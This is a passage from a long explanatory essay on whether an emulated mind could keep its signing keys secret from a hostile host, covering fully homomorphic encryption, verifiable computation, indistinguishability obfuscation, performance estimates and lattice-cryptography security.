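Adding two encrypted bits gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (XOR), since a 1 is stored as 32 and 32 + 32 wraps around to 0. Multiplying two bits gives 1 only if both are 1 (AND), and adding 1 to a bit flips it. Any digital circuit can be built from these operations, so a host that can add and multiply encrypted bits can run any circuit on them. Kun mentions that people have built a complete processor design this way, and *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable* (2025) describes a reprogrammable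 chip that carries out instructions on encrypted data.

An encrypted program can't skip steps based on the data it processes. To return x if a bit c is 1 and y otherwise, an ordinary program checks c and computes only the value it needs. The encrypted version has to compute both and then work out c·x + (1 − c)·y, because skipping one would reveal c to the host. Loops have to run for their maximum length for the same reason. *SoK* (Guan et al., 2026) reviews more than 125 works on running programs under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and concludes that this makes programs behave in an intrinsically different way.

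An emulated brain suits these rules in one respect, because the emulator makes the same calculation for every neuron at every step. The host can therefore run one circuit repeatedly, feeding each encrypted state into the next run. But an encrypted emulator can't save work by skipping connections from neurons that aren't firing, as an ordinary one can, because the host would then see which neurons were active.

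When Ada signs a promise to Ben under FHE, her key 7, her one-time number 8 and the response 10 are all ciphertext, as are her reading of the promise, her decision to sign it and her memory of signing. A debugger, a snapshot, a frozen memory chip or an interposer would give the host only ciphertext. Testing every number in memory against her public key would find no match, because the 7 is there only in encrypted form. As with a TEE, the host can still see when messages go in and out, and it could get her key from any unencrypted copy of her.

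### Who decrypts the signature?

Ada's signature leaves the host as ciphertext, and Ben can't check it until somebody decrypts it. Ada can't decrypt it herself, even if she knows the pair (3, 5), because anything she does with the pair is part of the encrypted computation. Running decryption there is bootstrapping, and its result is still encrypted.

Ada might give the decryption key to Ben, who would decrypt her signatures on his phone and publish them. The host then can't read anything without Ben's help, but as with her storage key, a bribe or a court order could get him to use the key against her. Ada can at least keep her letters to other people private from him. If she encrypts a letter with the recipient's public key while she is running, Ben can remove only the FHE layer, and the letter underneath is still encrypted.

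Even if Ben is loyal, he could expose Ada's private key by accident, because he can't tell from a ciphertext which part of Ada it came from. The host could send him the encrypted 7 instead of the encrypted response, and if he decrypted and published it, the host would have her private key. He can prevent this by checking that whatever he decrypts is a valid signature before he releases it. He has no such check for a letter, and the host could alter an encrypted letter so that its spacing or word choice encoded the key.

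If Ben decrypts anything he is sent and the host sees the answers, the host can work out the decryption key. It makes up a ciphertext with the pair (1, 0) and some number b. Ben's phone computes b − 3 and rounds it to 0 or 32. The host tries different values of b and finds that the answer is 0 when b is 18 and 1 when b is 20. The halfway point between 0 and 32 is 16, which must correspond to b = 19, so the first secret number is 19 − 16 = 3. Repeating this with the pair (0, 1) gives the second secret number, 5. The host can then decrypt all of Ada without Ben.

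A committee could hold the decryption key instead, with each member keeping a share (splitting keys between machines has its own difficulties). Miha Stopar notes in *Does FHE deserve this much attention?* that many blockchain systems built on FHE already work this way. No single member can read the data, but users have to trust that too many members won't conspire and that enough will stay online. If too many of Ada's committee went offline, she would keep running, but nobody outside could decrypt her output.

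Belfort Labs, a start-up from the Belgian university KU Leuven, demonstrated Bel-0, a chatbot that answers encrypted questions. Creating a set of keys takes an hour, so all the visitors shared one set. Belfort ran the computer and stored the keys, so it could read the conversations despite the encryption, according to Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*.

Ada could also destroy the decryption key. Her private key would then be as safe as the cryptography, but useless, because nobody could decrypt the signatures she made with it. She also couldn't complain to anyone outside about how the host was treating her. An obfuscated program that decrypted only certain outputs would avoid both problems, if anyone could build one securely.

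### Would an encrypted upload know her own thoughts?

Resch (2017) posed a dilemma on a mailing list. If an encrypted emulation is conscious, how can it access its own mental states without the decryption key? If it isn't conscious, it is a philosophical zombie, which acts like a person but experiences nothing, at least until someone decrypts it. Bruno Marchal replied that deleting the key would not change the mind's experience, but that the mind would have little chance of making itself known to people who could no longer decrypt it. He would refuse the procedure for that reason, as he would refuse teleportation if he learned that the operators had lost the key to the receiving box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a puzzle similar to Resch's in 2014.

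Ada can use her private key to sign while she stays encrypted, whichever view of consciousness is right. To use a memory, an emulation only needs its earlier states to affect its later ones in the right way, and they do so without anyone decrypting them. The encrypted 7 goes into the calculation of the encrypted response just as a plaintext 7 would, and the signature is the same once somebody decrypts it. Encryption stops other people from reading Ada's memories. It would stop her from experiencing them only if experience requires plaintext, and the signature would still be valid in that case.

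### Checking that the host ran the right program

FHE keeps the host from reading Ada's data but not from changing it. Suppose her signing program stores a bit that is 1 if she has approved a contract and 0 if she has refused. She refuses, so the program stores the encrypted 0 from earlier, (4, 9) with 59. The host adds 32 to the 59 and gets 91, which is 27 modulo 64. This decrypts to 27 − 57 = −30, which is 34 modulo 64. Since 34 is close to 32, the bit is read as 1, meaning that Ada approved the contract.

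The host would only need to know where the emulator keeps the bit, which it could learn from the emulator's code. It wouldn't need to know what Ada had decided. Ben would receive a valid signature on a contract that she had turned down. The host could also skip simulating parts of her brain to save money, or run a different program.

Researchers who measure the speed of FHE often set this problem aside. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, meaning one that tries to learn what it can but runs the program it was given. This is a reasonable assumption about a company that wants to keep its customers, but Ada is worried about hosts that might not be honest.

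Verifiable FHE adds a short proof that an encrypted output came from running the agreed program on the agreed encrypted input. Ben can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing Ada's data. If he decrypts only outputs that have a valid proof, the host can no longer flip her refusal, pass off the 7 as a response or send him ciphertexts it made up. But the proof would still be valid if the host ran the right program on misleading news or on an old copy of Ada.

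Stopar describes verifiable FHE as an active research problem, with higher overheads and less mature tools than the equivalent proofs for computations that several parties run together. People disagree about how soon it will be practical. For Ada, the host would have to prove that it had done every step of the emulation and every bootstrap correctly.

### How slow would she be?

Nobody has run an emulated brain under FHE, so any estimate has to combine the computing power an ordinary emulation needs with an FHE slowdown measured on other computations. Suppose a cluster as powerful as Colossus could run an unencrypted Ada in real time, in line with Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.

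The crudest way to run an encrypted upload would be gate by gate, with a bootstrap after each operation on a pair of bits. *Sub Millisecond TFHE Bootstrapping on GPU* reports that one such gate takes 10.3 milliseconds on a server with 192 processor cores and 0.811 milliseconds on one H100 GPU. The GPU can process 28,620 gates a second by working on many at once. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond* reports 189,000 bootstraps a second on eight H100s, with each bootstrap handling a 4-bit number instead of a single bit.

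A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. If the emulator updates each one a thousand times a second, and each update takes a hundred gates, Ada needs 10¹⁹ gates a second. An H100 computes 28,620 gates a second, so she would need about 350 trillion of them. If each of the server's 192 processor cores computed its own gate, the server would compute at most 19,000 a second, and she would need over 500 trillion servers.

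Ada would do much better with CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of approximate numbers into each ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once. Approximate numbers would probably do for a brain, which is noisy anyway, though her signing program would need exact ones. Packing also saves memory. In one scheme Kun describes, a single encrypted integer takes up about 25 kilobytes. If each byte of Ada's petabyte of memory were encrypted as a separate integer of that size, she would need 25,000 petabytes.

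The best measurements of CKKS on a large network come from language models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion connection strengths, on 128 encrypted tokens (words or parts of words). This took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 would need at least about 5 milliseconds, the time it takes to read the model's 16 gigabytes from memory, so encryption makes the run up to about 20,000 times slower. This fits an IEEE Spectrum report, reproduced on Slashdot, that FHE takes thousands or tens of thousands of times longer than ordinary computing on today's processors and GPUs.

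Specialised chips could narrow the gap. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, which does the mathematical operations of FHE between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. That could cancel most of a 10,000-fold slowdown relative to an unencrypted Xeon, but an unencrypted Ada would run on faster GPUs. The table assumes that FHE makes a Xeon 10,000 times slower and that one GPU does ordinary arithmetic about 300 times as fast as a Xeon.

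| Hardware | Slowdown compared with unencrypted GPUs | Time to run one second of Ada's life on as many chips as Colossus has |
|---|---|---|
| Server processors | About 3 million | 5 weeks |
| H100 GPUs | About 20,000 | 5 and a half hours |
| Heracles | About 500 to 3,000 | 9 to 50 minutes |
| Christiano's guess for future FHE | 100 to 1,000 | 2 to 17 minutes |

The row for Heracles is the least certain, because Intel's figures are for individual operations and a whole program also has to move data around. If FHE slows a Xeon by more than a factor of 10,000, the first and third rows get worse in proportion.

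Christiano guessed in 2021 that FHE would eventually settle at a slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times. The GPU figure would have to improve 20-fold to reach 1,000 and 200-fold to reach 100, which no longer looks far-fetched. In September 2026, Fan et al. ran the same model on 128 tokens in 366.4 seconds on one H100, where an earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds. Most of the speedup came from arranging the numbers better inside the ciphertexts. Two months later, You et al. cut the time to 94.5 seconds.

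Bel-0 may already be in Christiano's range by one measure. Clubic, citing WIRED, reports that Bel-0 costs Belfort over 600 times as much to run as an ordinary model and writes about two words a second instead of 140. But the comparison depends heavily on which ordinary model is used and how efficiently it runs. Bel-0 also often makes mistakes and loses track of the conversation between questions.

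Ada would probably be harder to run encrypted than a language model of the same size. Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's text but leave the model's connection strengths in plaintext on the server. Ada's connection strengths hold her memories, so she would have to encrypt those too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a plaintext one. Her irregular wiring would also add work. A language model multiplies large grids of numbers that pack neatly into ciphertexts, whereas each neuron in a brain sends signals to thousands of others scattered around it. Simulating those signals would involve moving numbers between positions in a ciphertext, which is one of the slower operations in CKKS.

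Adding GPUs helps only up to a point, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. One CKKS bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100 and 11.5 milliseconds on eight (You et al.). Suppose Ada's brain advances in steps of one millisecond and needs one bootstrap per step. If a bootstrap still took 11.5 milliseconds, she would run at least 11.5 times slower than real time, however many machines she had, and would experience at most about a month each calendar year.

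Proving that the host ran the right program would require still more computation. Christiano thought that checking a large outsourced computation might eventually multiply the computation needed by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. On the GPU figures, each second of Ada's life would then take between 11 hours and 23 days to run.

It would be practical for Ada to encrypt only her signing program. The main secret step in a signature is s = k + e·x, where k is a one-time number, e is a public challenge and x is her private key. Because e is public, the multiplication amounts to roughly 128 additions of 256-bit numbers. At about five gates per bit, that is about 160,000 gates, or about six seconds' work for one H100. Keeping the result within range and preparing the one-time number would add to this, but a minute's delay is acceptable when signing a contract. The host could not read her private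 key but could still get the program to sign with it, as when only the signing program runs in a TEE.

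## Can a program be published without revealing the key inside it?

FHE leaves Ada dependent on whoever holds the decryption key. She wouldn't need that person if she could put the decryption key, or her signing key, inside a program that the host can run but can't understand. The program would then output her signatures in plaintext, and Ben could check them. Barak and colleagues' theorem rules out a perfect obfuscator, so cryptographers have mostly pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

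### What iO promises

An iO scheme takes a program and returns a scrambled version of it, making random choices along the way. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The scrambled program gives the same output as the original on every input.
2. Its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the original's.
3. If two programs, A and B, have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell a scrambled A from a scrambled B.

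Formally, condition 3 applies to every reasonably fast test D that receives a scrambled program and outputs 0 or 1. The difference between Pr[D(iO(A)) = 1] and Pr[D(iO(B)) = 1] must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the scheme's keys get longer. This must hold even if the test's designer has the original code of both A and B.

The definition doesn't mention secrets. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, point out that iO is weak on its own, because it could exist even if attackers could forge every digital signature. In that world, a computer could quickly find the smallest program with any given behaviour. An obfuscator that did this would turn A and B into the same program, which meets condition 3, but Ada's key might be readable in that program.

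Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 why the definition is still useful. Suppose some clever version of Ada's signing program, not yet discovered, hides her key. Ada pads her ordinary program with instructions that do nothing, so that it is as long as the clever version, and then scrambles it. If the host could extract her key from the result, it could also extract the key from a scrambled copy of the clever version. Otherwise, its success or failure would tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. But anyone who has the clever version can scramble it, so they could extract the key too, and the clever version would not hide the key.

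Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides whatever any program of the same size and behaviour could hide, a property called best-possible obfuscation. Ada therefore needs a reason to think that a version of her program that hides the key exists, but she doesn't need to find it.

### A program that signs only permitted messages

Sometimes it obviously does, as in an example from *How obfuscation can help Ethereum*. Suppose Ada wants a program that signs only two messages, her promise to Ben and her rent payment, and uses a fixed rule to compute the one-time number for each. The promise has the same signature as before, R = 3 and s = 10. If the rent payment has the one-time number 4 and the challenge 3, its signature is R = 16 and s = 3.

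Another program could store those two signatures in a list and return an error for any other message. It would behave exactly like the signing program without containing the 7. So if Ada pads the signing program to the length of the list program and scrambles it, the host learns no more about her key than the two signatures reveal.

Ada could give the host the list instead. But if the program has to sign a wide range of messages, such as any payment below a hundred coins to anyone, the list would be too long to store, and so would a program padded to match its length.

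Amit Sahai and Brent Waters solved this problem in 2014 with punctured keys, which work for every message except one. Punctured keys need a different kind of signature from Schnorr's. Ada has a master secret and a public one-way function that turns any secret into two new ones, a left and a right. To sign a three-bit message, she starts from the master secret and goes left for each 0 and right for each 1, and the last secret she reaches is the signature.

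Suppose she never wants to sign the message 101. She can replace the master secret with three secrets from lower down, at 0, 11 and 100. The secret at 0 lets her sign the four messages that begin with 0, the secret at 11 lets her sign 110 and 111, and the secret at 100 is itself the signature on 100. She can't sign 101, because that would mean running the one-way function backwards. For 256-bit messages, a punctured key contains 256 secrets.

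Ada could scramble either of two programs. The full program contains the master secret but returns an error when asked to sign 101. The punctured program contains only the three lower secrets and also returns an error for 101. They give the same output on every input, so if Ada pads them to the same length, the host can't tell which one she scrambled. Nobody could forge a signature on 101 from the punctured program, because it lacks the necessary information. If the host could forge one from the full program, it could tell the two programs apart by whether the forgery worked, so it can't forge one from the full program either.

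Ben needs a way to check such signatures without being able to make them. Sahai and Waters would give him another scrambled program, which computes the correct signature and compares a hash of it with a hash of the one he received. By a similar argument, he can't use this program to forge signatures.

The proof works for any single forbidden message that the forger chooses in advance. To cover a forger who chooses later, cryptographers usually need the stronger assumption that attackers fail even with far more computing time. The proof also doesn't cover Schnorr signatures, whose keys weren't designed to be punctured, and Bitcoin wouldn't accept the new kind of signature. Ada would have to rely on the best-possible guarantee for her Schnorr key. Under either scheme, the host can get any permitted message signed whenever it likes.

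### Christiano's controller

Protecting all of Ada this way raises a difficulty, because iO applies to circuits, which take an input of fixed size, run once and stop, whereas Ada should run for years. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano gets around this by obfuscating a circuit that advances her by one step. This circuit, which he calls the controller, contains a secret key of its own. At the start, someone uses that key to encrypt and sign Ada's state. Each step then goes like this:

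1. The host gives the controller Ada's encrypted state and any input that has arrived, such as a letter from Ben.
2. The controller checks the signature on the state and stops if it is wrong.
3. It decrypts the state.
4. It runs Ada and her virtual home for one step with the new input.
5. It encrypts and signs the new state, and returns this together with any output in plaintext.

The host saves the new state and supplies it again at the next step. Ada's signing key, the 7, is part of the encrypted state. When she signs her promise, the scrambled circuit multiplies by 7 internally and outputs only the 3 and the 10.

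An honest host can run Ada indefinitely without holding any key, and can move her to another computer by copying two files. If a hostile host changes one bit of her state, the signature check fails. Christiano says such a host can only run several copies of her, rewind her to old snapshots or stop her early. It also decides which inputs reach her, but the home limits their effect on her. Ada chooses whether and how to hear each message, and can pause herself for as long as she wants. Christiano estimates that the home could use terabytes of memory before it added much to the cost of running her.

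Christiano only sketches this and leaves the security analysis to the reader, which he jokes is especially hazardous in cryptography. The definition of iO doesn't directly guarantee that the controller's key stays hidden, so someone would have to prove it, perhaps with punctured keys. Like a white-box program, the controller would also have to compute its own random numbers, here from its secret key, the state and the input.

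### Letting FHE do most of the work

A human brain is far too large to simulate inside an obfuscated circuit, so Christiano suggests having the host run Ada under FHE and obfuscating only the controller, which contains the FHE decryption key. When Ada sends a message, the controller decrypts it only if the host supplies a valid short proof that it ran the computation correctly, as in verifiable FHE.

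This controller would hold the decryption key instead of Ben or the committee. The host couldn't bribe it or wait for it to go offline.

The proofs must remain secure even if the host can rewind the program that makes them, though Christiano doesn't expect this to be a serious obstacle. Short proofs also don't fit iO's guarantee, which covers only programs that give the same output on every input. False short proofs exist, though nobody can feasibly find one, so a controller that accepts them differs on a few inputs from one that rejects them. A full security proof would need a different kind of proof or a stronger form of obfuscation.

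Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose almost the same arrangement for confidential programs on the Ethereum blockchain. They call the obfuscated circuit root iO and say it uses "indistinguishability/ideal obfuscation", so it may require ideal obfuscation, the stronger form. One such circuit could serve every application, so an upload might share it with many others instead of paying for her own. Three components are still missing in practical form: FHE with proofs of correct computation, a way to generate pseudorandom numbers inside the obfuscated circuit, and a way to check proofs inside it.

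### Four ways to build an obfuscator

Canetti and colleagues write that for more than a decade after the first formal definitions of obfuscation, cryptographers could obfuscate only a few very simple kinds of program, such as one that recognises a single secret input. The first candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) of general programs appeared in 2013.

| Approach | What its security rests on | State in 2026 |
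|---|---|---|
| Multilinear maps (from 2013) | Maps that designers had analysed only in an idealised form | Attackers broke many versions |
| Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) | Four assumptions, including LWE and one about elliptic curves | Far too slow to run |
| Diamond iO (2025) | LWE and two newer relatives of it | Partly built |
| Local mixing | New assumptions about random reversible circuits | In development, after an outsider broke one implementation |

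A multilinear map lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them a limited number of times, and test whether the result is zero. With FHE the host never sees a result, but the zero test gives it an output it can read. Attackers used the test to break the maps, because each result of zero could reveal an equation about the map's secrets, and they broke the maps again after designers repaired them.

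In later schemes, the obfuscated program is a compressed store of disposable programs, each of which works for only one input. To run the obfuscated program on an input, the host unpacks the disposable program for that input and runs it. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai used this structure to build the first scheme proven secure under relatively well-understood assumptions. If those assumptions hold, iO is possible. But unpacking takes so much computation that Canetti and colleagues call general obfuscation of this kind purely theoretical.

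*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) speeds up the unpacking. Many iO schemes start from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Older methods of converting functional encryption to iO ran the encryption procedure inside itself, once for each bit of input. Diamond iO replaces this nesting with multiplications of matrices (grids of numbers). Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and reduces it to less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. Almost all the remaining time is spent decrypting the functional encryption, which Diamond iO doesn't speed up.

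However, the scheme requires a larger set of assumptions. Besides LWE, it needs "private-coin evasive LWE", in which the attacker gets extra hints about the secret, and a new assumption called all-product LWE. To cover all programs, it also relies on an idealised model of a pseudorandom function.

According to Privacy and Scaling Explorations' 2026 roadmap for *Machina iO*, the project was 20% complete, with basic components working in code and others still being designed. The team planned to demonstrate obfuscation of programs with 64-bit inputs later that year, or at least estimate the hardware required. A 64-bit input can hold eight letters of text, enough for a very short instruction but only a quarter of the length of the hashes that signature schemes normally sign.

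Local mixing uses neither lattices nor multilinear maps. Canetti and colleagues start with a program made of reversible operations, such as replacing bit a with a XOR b, which undoes itself when repeated. The obfuscator repeatedly replaces a short stretch of the program with a random one that has the same effect, until the original structure has spread through the whole program. The obfuscated program's length grows only in proportion to the original's, which makes this approach much more efficient in theory.

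The security of local mixing depends on the assumption that the shorter stretches of a long enough random circuit with a given behaviour reveal nothing. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that one form of this assumption might be impossible to disprove efficiently even if false. Buterin covered local mixing in the last part of a 2026 series on obfuscation, and bitbank's *Ethereum共同創業者Vitalik氏、暗号化技術「Local Mixing」を解説* reports that the technique needs more testing before practical use.

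### The $10,000 bounty

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo their implementation of local mixing. They generated a random program of 1,024 operations on 64 bits and obfuscated it into more than 200,000 operations. To win, someone had to find an equivalent program of 1,024 operations or fewer. In *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty*, the programmer Killari (2025) explains how methods that compilers use to shorten code made this possible.

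Killari first built a table, over a gigabyte, of every program with up to three operations on four variables. Killari then took stretches of two to ten operations from the obfuscated program, looked up each one's effect in the table, and replaced it with the shortest equivalent. This alone cut the program to fewer than 100,000 operations.

Operations that cancel out are often separated by unrelated ones, so Killari also swapped neighbouring operations at random wherever their order made no difference. Stretches with five to eight variables were too large for the table, but removing an unneeded variable made some of them small enough. The program eventually shrank to 1,023 operations and later to fewer than 800, which made it shorter than the organisers' original program.

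Nobody could compare the two programs on all 2⁶⁴ inputs, so Killari and the organisers compared them on random samples. The organisers accepted the result and said a bug in their obfuscator had made the challenge easier. Killari reports that Canetti and colleagues had considered this kind of attack and expected a correct implementation to resist it.

The challenge program contained no key. Shrinking a program is also not quite the same as breaking iO, since two equivalent programs might shrink to the same result. Still, Ada couldn't trust an obfuscator whose work a host can undo a few lines at a time. The bounty's outcome is strong evidence against that implementation and weaker evidence against local mixing, which nobody has proved secure.

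### How slow is it?

*Lattice-Based SNARGs and Their Application to More Efficient Obfuscation* (Boneh, Ishai and colleagues, 2017) puts the constant factors in obfuscation at 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Condition 2 allows this because it limits only how fast the overhead grows with program size. If each step of the original program became 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years to run each original step.

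In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed Jain, Lin and Sahai's result as theory but wrote that simple calculations would take multiple days. He thought indistinguishability obfuscation might follow the path of fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and mature in twenty to thirty years. In a comment, the cryptographer Chris Peikert pointed out that FHE had made most of its progress in a single decade.

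In 2021, Christiano estimated the slowdown at around ten billion times. At that rate, one second of Ada's life would take about 317 years on a cluster that could run her unprotected in real time. A signing program that normally finishes in a ten-thousandth of a second would take about 12 days. His estimate looks optimistic compared with the published schemes. According to Unchained, Buterin wrote in a June 2026 essay that schemes with conservative settings have expected running times "longer than the lifetime of the universe".

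Buterin attributes the heavy computation in these obfuscation schemes to their combining nearly every cryptographic tool of the past twenty years. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography's Ultimate Challenge* lists fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), functional encryption and several others, often nested inside each other. Security proofs that need stronger assumptions or larger keys add further computation.

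Buterin sees three ways forward, which are to streamline the lattice schemes, accept bolder assumptions, or find new methods that don't use lattices. He compares today's lattice schemes to short proofs in 2010, before researchers made them practical, and thinks that researchers and AI tools could now make the schemes many orders of magnitude faster. The Turkish report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi* quotes his hope that running times might fall to "only a day" on a powerful graphics card. In December 2026, after Anthropic's attack on some lattice problems, he called for alternatives to lattices as a backup. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that he named local mixing and tensor-product obfuscation as existing examples.

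If each run of the controller took a day, Christiano's original design would still be useless to Ada, because the controller has to run at every step of her emulation. The variant that needs less computation runs the controller only when she sends something out. A day's wait for a signed contract is tolerable, and at current GPU speeds she would live only about four seconds in that day under FHE, so FHE would slow her down more than the controller would.

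Christiano thinks that a combination of FHE, short proofs and a small controller might eventually need as little as twice the computing power of an unprotected upload, though he also finds a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. Reaching a factor of two would require large improvements in all three parts, and the controller needs the most.

### Bugs and persuasion

An obfuscated program does exactly what the original does, including its bugs. Suppose a malformed letter makes the software in Ada's home send back the wrong part of its memory, and that part contains the 7. The controller would release it, because the program did produce that output. The host can restart her from the same snapshot and try trillions of malformed letters until one works. Christiano thinks this attack would succeed with today's software engineering unless the home were extremely simple. In the long run, though,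 he expects building a secure home to be easier than making the cryptography fast enough.

A program that only signs permitted messages is a smaller target, but its weak point is the rule that decides what it may sign. If the rule allows payments of up to a hundred coins but doesn't limit their number, the host can empty Ada's account with a series of valid signatures.

The host might also talk Ada into giving away her secrets, for example by convincing her that she must reveal her code to be rescued from a failing machine. Christiano suggests that an upload could deny herself the ability to inspect her own source code, or restrict herself in other ways. Ada could likewise have the home sign for her without ever showing her the key. Christiano still thinks that enough persuasion could probably get an upload into trouble, especially if the host can rewind her and try a different argument each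 time.

### Copies made before the obfuscation

Obfuscation protects Ada only once it is finished. Before that, somebody has her scan in plaintext, and the computer that builds the controller has to have its key. Christiano's plan ends with distributing the obfuscated home and "hopefully" destroying any unprotected copies. Nobody can prove they have deleted a file, and a scanning clinic might have backups that its staff have forgotten.

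A leftover copy of the controller's key would do the most damage. Whoever has it can decrypt every state the controller produces, and so read any signing key Ada creates later. Suegami and Bottazzi's design reduces this risk by letting several parties carry out the obfuscation together, so that the secrets stay hidden if at least one party is honest. Ada could choose parties with little reason to cooperate against her, and take part herself before the scan.

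Ada's keys could still be exposed during the scan. If the FHE encryption key already exists when the scan starts, the scanner can encrypt her data as it comes in, and only the scanner's own computer needs to handle the plaintext. But if that computer keeps a plaintext copy, its owner can run Ada unencrypted on ordinary hardware, with all the memories and keys she had on the day of the scan.

Ada can limit the harm to her property by creating a new signing key after she wakes up inside the obfuscated home. The old copy doesn't contain the new key, and nobody can recompute it from the copy as long as the home derives its random numbers from a secret that was never in the scan. The copy could still call Ben, sound exactly like Ada and ask him to register a different key. He would need to insist on evidence that only the controller can produce, such as a signature he can check with a public key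 published when the parties built the controller.

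## How long would encryption protect a stored mind?

Even if no plaintext copy of Ada survives, her host can save an encrypted snapshot and wait until better mathematics or computers let it decrypt the file. Internet engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that most human traffic on the company's network already used encryption meant to guard against it.

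If Ada's signing key looks weak, she can withdraw it and register a new one, but a snapshot from this year will always contain her letters and memories up to this year, however often she changes her keys. A company's records usually stop mattering after a few decades, while Ada might live for centuries, and the host could still start a copy of her from the old snapshot and question it.

The snapshot's size protects her a little. If FHE encrypted each byte of her memory separately, one snapshot would fill a million 25-terabyte disks. But packing makes it much smaller, and the encrypted file she would take to a TEE would fit on about 40 of those disks.

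### Computing the key from the public key

Some future attacks on Ada's signing key need no access to her memory. Her public key is 13, and anyone who finds the exponent that makes a power of 2 equal 13 modulo 23 has her private key, 7. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to solve this problem at real key sizes. His method would break RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so Ben's key would be as exposed as Ada's, even though he keeps it in his pocket.

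Cloudflare's *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that most signatures on the internet are short-lived, so it is enough to replace them before a quantum computer can forge them. Encryption is more urgent because an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. When Ada moved into a TEE, Ben encrypted her storage key with the loader's public key and sent it across the internet. Her file can be encrypted with AES, which is secure against quantum computers as far as anyone knows. But if the loader's key pair used elliptic curves, a host that recorded Ben's message could one day use a quantum computer to extract the storage key and open the file. Ben can use a quantum-resistant key pair for her next move, but that won't protect a message the host has already recorded.

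The National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on 2 December 2026 as American officials pressed for a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) cites a joint statement by the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA that the government had sped up its own move. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, one of NIST's elliptic curves. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the government's earlier deadlines for its most important systems were the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for signatures.

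### Plain and structured LWE

Many of the quantum-resistant replacements rest on lattice problems such as LWE, as does the FHE that would encrypt Ada's mind. In the toy version of LWE, every noisy equation had its own random multipliers: 10 and 7 for the first, 4 and 9 for the second. This is plain, or unstructured, LWE. Ring-LWE is a structured version that gets several equations from the same multipliers. With Ada's secret, (3, 5), the numbers 10 and 7 give two equations before the noise goes in:

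- 10·3 − 7·5 = −5, which is 59 modulo 64
- 7·3 + 10·5 = 71, which is 7 modulo 64

The second equation reuses the first one's multipliers in a different order, with one sign changed. For a secret of 1,024 numbers, plain LWE needs about a million random multipliers to produce 1,024 equations, whereas Ring-LWE needs only 1,024. Because of this pattern, the fast Fourier transform can also replace about a million multiplications with roughly ten thousand steps. Module-LWE is a compromise between plain LWE and Ring-LWE that arranges several smaller rings in a grid. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's standards for quantum-resistant key exchange and signatures, use Module-LWE.

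Efficient FHE depends on these savings. CKKS needs a ring for its packing. TFHE, which computes bit by bit, encrypts the bits with plain LWE but uses a ring to bootstrap them quickly. But the ring also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an unreleased Claude model. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. The running time of such an algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the key length but much more slowly than exponentially.

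Two invented formulas show why this can matter in theory but not in practice. Suppose the old attack on a secret of n numbers takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. When n is 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the new one is too slow to be worth using. When n is about a million, the old attack takes 2 to the power 262,144 steps, and the new one takes only 2 to the power 8,000.

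The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that real keys are on the safe side of this crossover. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports the group's estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Reviewers told NPR that the attack would also need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These estimates don't apply exactly to CKKS, which uses larger rings and a much larger modulus than the two standards.

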